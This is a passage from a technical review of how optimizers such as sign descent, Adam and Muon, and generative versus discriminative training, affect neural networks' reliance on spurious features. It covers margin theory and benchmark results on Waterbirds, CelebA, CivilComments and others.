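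Sign descent also behaves differently from gradient descent under a statistical skew. On the four-point dataset with p = 0.9 and B = 1, it first raises both weights equally, so the ratio of spurious to core weight starts at 1, compared with 0.8 for gradient descent. Once the spurious weight reaches 1.10, it stays within one step of that value while the core weight keeps growing at a constant rate. With a step size of 0.01, the ratio falls to 0.1 after about 1,100 steps, compared with about ten million for plain gradient descent with the same step size.

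The architecture can change which norm is minimized even if the optimizer stays the same. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, for each input coordinate, and their product is the coordinate's effective weight. The smallest u² + v² for a given product is 2|uv|, so the network's margin problem minimizes the sum of the absolute effective weights. On the first dataset above, the minimum puts all the weight on the spurious coordinate and has a squared parameter norm of 2. The solution that uses only core coordinates has a squared parameter norm of 20, but it is also a stationary point. Gradient descent ends there if both spurious weights start at zero, because they stay at zero when each one's gradient is proportional to the other. From a random start, the spurious coordinate eventually dominates.

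### When the theorems on other norms hold

Adam normally adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid division by zero. As the gradients vanish, this constant dominates the denominator and Adam starts to behave like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, leave the constant out because it is usually negligible during real training. Batch size can also change which classifier Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, run on one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the max-margin classifier under the largest-coordinate norm at any batch size.

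For homogeneous networks, *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) showed that each steepest-descent method approaches stationary points of the margin problem defined by that method's norm. Gronich and Vardi extended this result to Adam and to Muon, a newer optimizer, for networks with smooth activations. They assumed that step sizes shrink and that the direction of the parameters converges.

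Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but has all nonzero singular values equal to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. The matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a single weight vector, this is the Euclidean norm, and Muon without momentum reduces to normalized gradient descent.

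In practice, Muon only approximates this replacement, using five rounds of a polynomial formula and a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that this approximation leads a linear classifier with matrix inputs back to the Euclidean max-margin direction. For a single training point whose input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, exact Muon weights the two entries equally, while practical Muon ends up weighting them 2 to 1, as gradient descent does. As with Adam, this happens because the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient once the gradient is tiny compared with the stability constant.

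But the theorem covers only very small steps. The five rounds multiply small singular values by about 485, so for the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem's condition allows a step size of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. People train with far larger steps, so exact Muon may be the better guide to behavior during ordinary training.

### Experiments comparing optimizers

In the digit-and-vehicle experiment of Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, replacing SGD with Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 14.2%. After they refitted the last layer on balanced data, accuracy was 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD, so the optimizer had changed the features as well as the final weights. In a second test, the color of a patch in the corner of MNIST digits matched the class in training and was swapped in the test images. Adam scored 86% and SGD scored 66.6%. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy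 on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

They explain this by the kind of boundary a network learns. They proved that when the data form clusters best separated by a bent boundary, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns a straight boundary from one feature, while sign descent learns a bent boundary from two features. In the patch experiment, the SGD network made the same prediction as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network did so on 84%.

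*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon with Signum and normalized gradient descent with momentum on colored digits, where color matched the digit 99% of the time. All three were nearly perfect on the majority group, but Muon did better on the minority group, especially early in training.

The theory covers a linear model with squared error, where gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, while exact Muon without momentum learns all patterns at the same rate. In an example with three classes making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the formulas imply that gradient descent takes about 370, 540 and 710 steps to come within 10% of the final weight for each class. This version of Muon takes at most 80 steps for any of them. Both methods reach the same final solution, so the theory predicts that Muon helps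 only if training stops early.

Learning everything at once can also backfire. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one lit pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depended on the digit, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, and as the pixel became brighter the order reversed. They argue that SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps while that feature is the digit. (Stopping at the peak requires test images without the spurious feature, which a practitioner may not have.)

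The linear example has a similar reversal at b = 0.1, but both shares are only 1% there, so it can't explain a large effect when the core signal is spread that widely. When the core signal is spread over 4 coordinates, the reversal comes at b = 0.5 and both shares are 20%. Optimizer comparisons also use different step sizes, and Barsbey and colleagues found that step size alone changes how much a network relies on spurious features.

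### Generative classifiers

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning they are trained to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns how likely each input is given each label, then combines this with how common each label is to pick the most probable one. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) reasoned in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that such a model cannot rely on the background alone, because it has to model the whole image.

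For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture given its class. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and chose the class for which the model removed the noise most accurately. For text, they put a class marker at the start of each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that follow. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without group labels. Besides ordinary training, they tested three methods designed to counter spurious features. Camelyon (tissue images from several hospitals) and FMoW (satellite images) were the two of the five benchmarks that were new to this comparison.

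In this table, the second number in each pair is accuracy on the worst group, except that for Camelyon it is accuracy at a new hospital, and for FMoW it is accuracy on the worst region in a later period.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training, average / worst | Best of the three other methods, worst | Generative, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
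| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative models did best on the harder measure every time, but by only half a point on CelebA. The Waterbirds baseline is unusually weak, probably because the networks had no pretraining. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet had 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better. The diffusion model also used a pretrained image encoder. Replacing that encoder with a simple one fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

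The cleanest test of the loss's effect is on CivilComments, where Li and colleagues trained the same architecture in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted the label, 35.4% when it predicted the words and then the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the words given the label. The second result shows that learning to model text was not enough by itself. They also measured how strongly each comment affected the parameter updates. In the discriminative model, the effect of majority comments soon vanished, as the theory of exponential losses predicts, while in the generative model the effect persisted for both groups.

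So the objective matters when the architecture is held fixed. But average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8% in the same comparison, and some of the worst-group gain could come from labeling comments toxic more readily. The result also doesn't show that every discriminative loss is at fault. The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues are discriminative too, and they also improved worst-group accuracy.

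Li and colleagues' linear experiment supports the same conclusion. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a normal distribution with a shared covariance. The data resembled those of Puli and colleagues, with some noise in the core feature. When that noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, logistic regression had a large gap between groups, while discriminant analysis had almost none. But with balanced classes and more points than coordinates, discriminant analysis gives weights in the same direction as least squares, which is a discriminative method. The difference may therefore come more from squared error than from modeling the input.

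Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 reversed the result, and logistic regression did better than discriminant analysis on the combined data from both groups and on the minority group. Discriminant analysis gives the spurious feature too much weight because it treats this two-valued feature as if it were normally distributed. With unlimited data, it gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.4, and classifies about 63% of new minority points correctly. Logistic regression reaches about 84%, and the core feature alone would reach 95%.

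Generative classification also takes a lot of computation. With two classes, Li and colleagues ran the diffusion model 200 times to classify one picture, and they describe this much computation as impractical for now.
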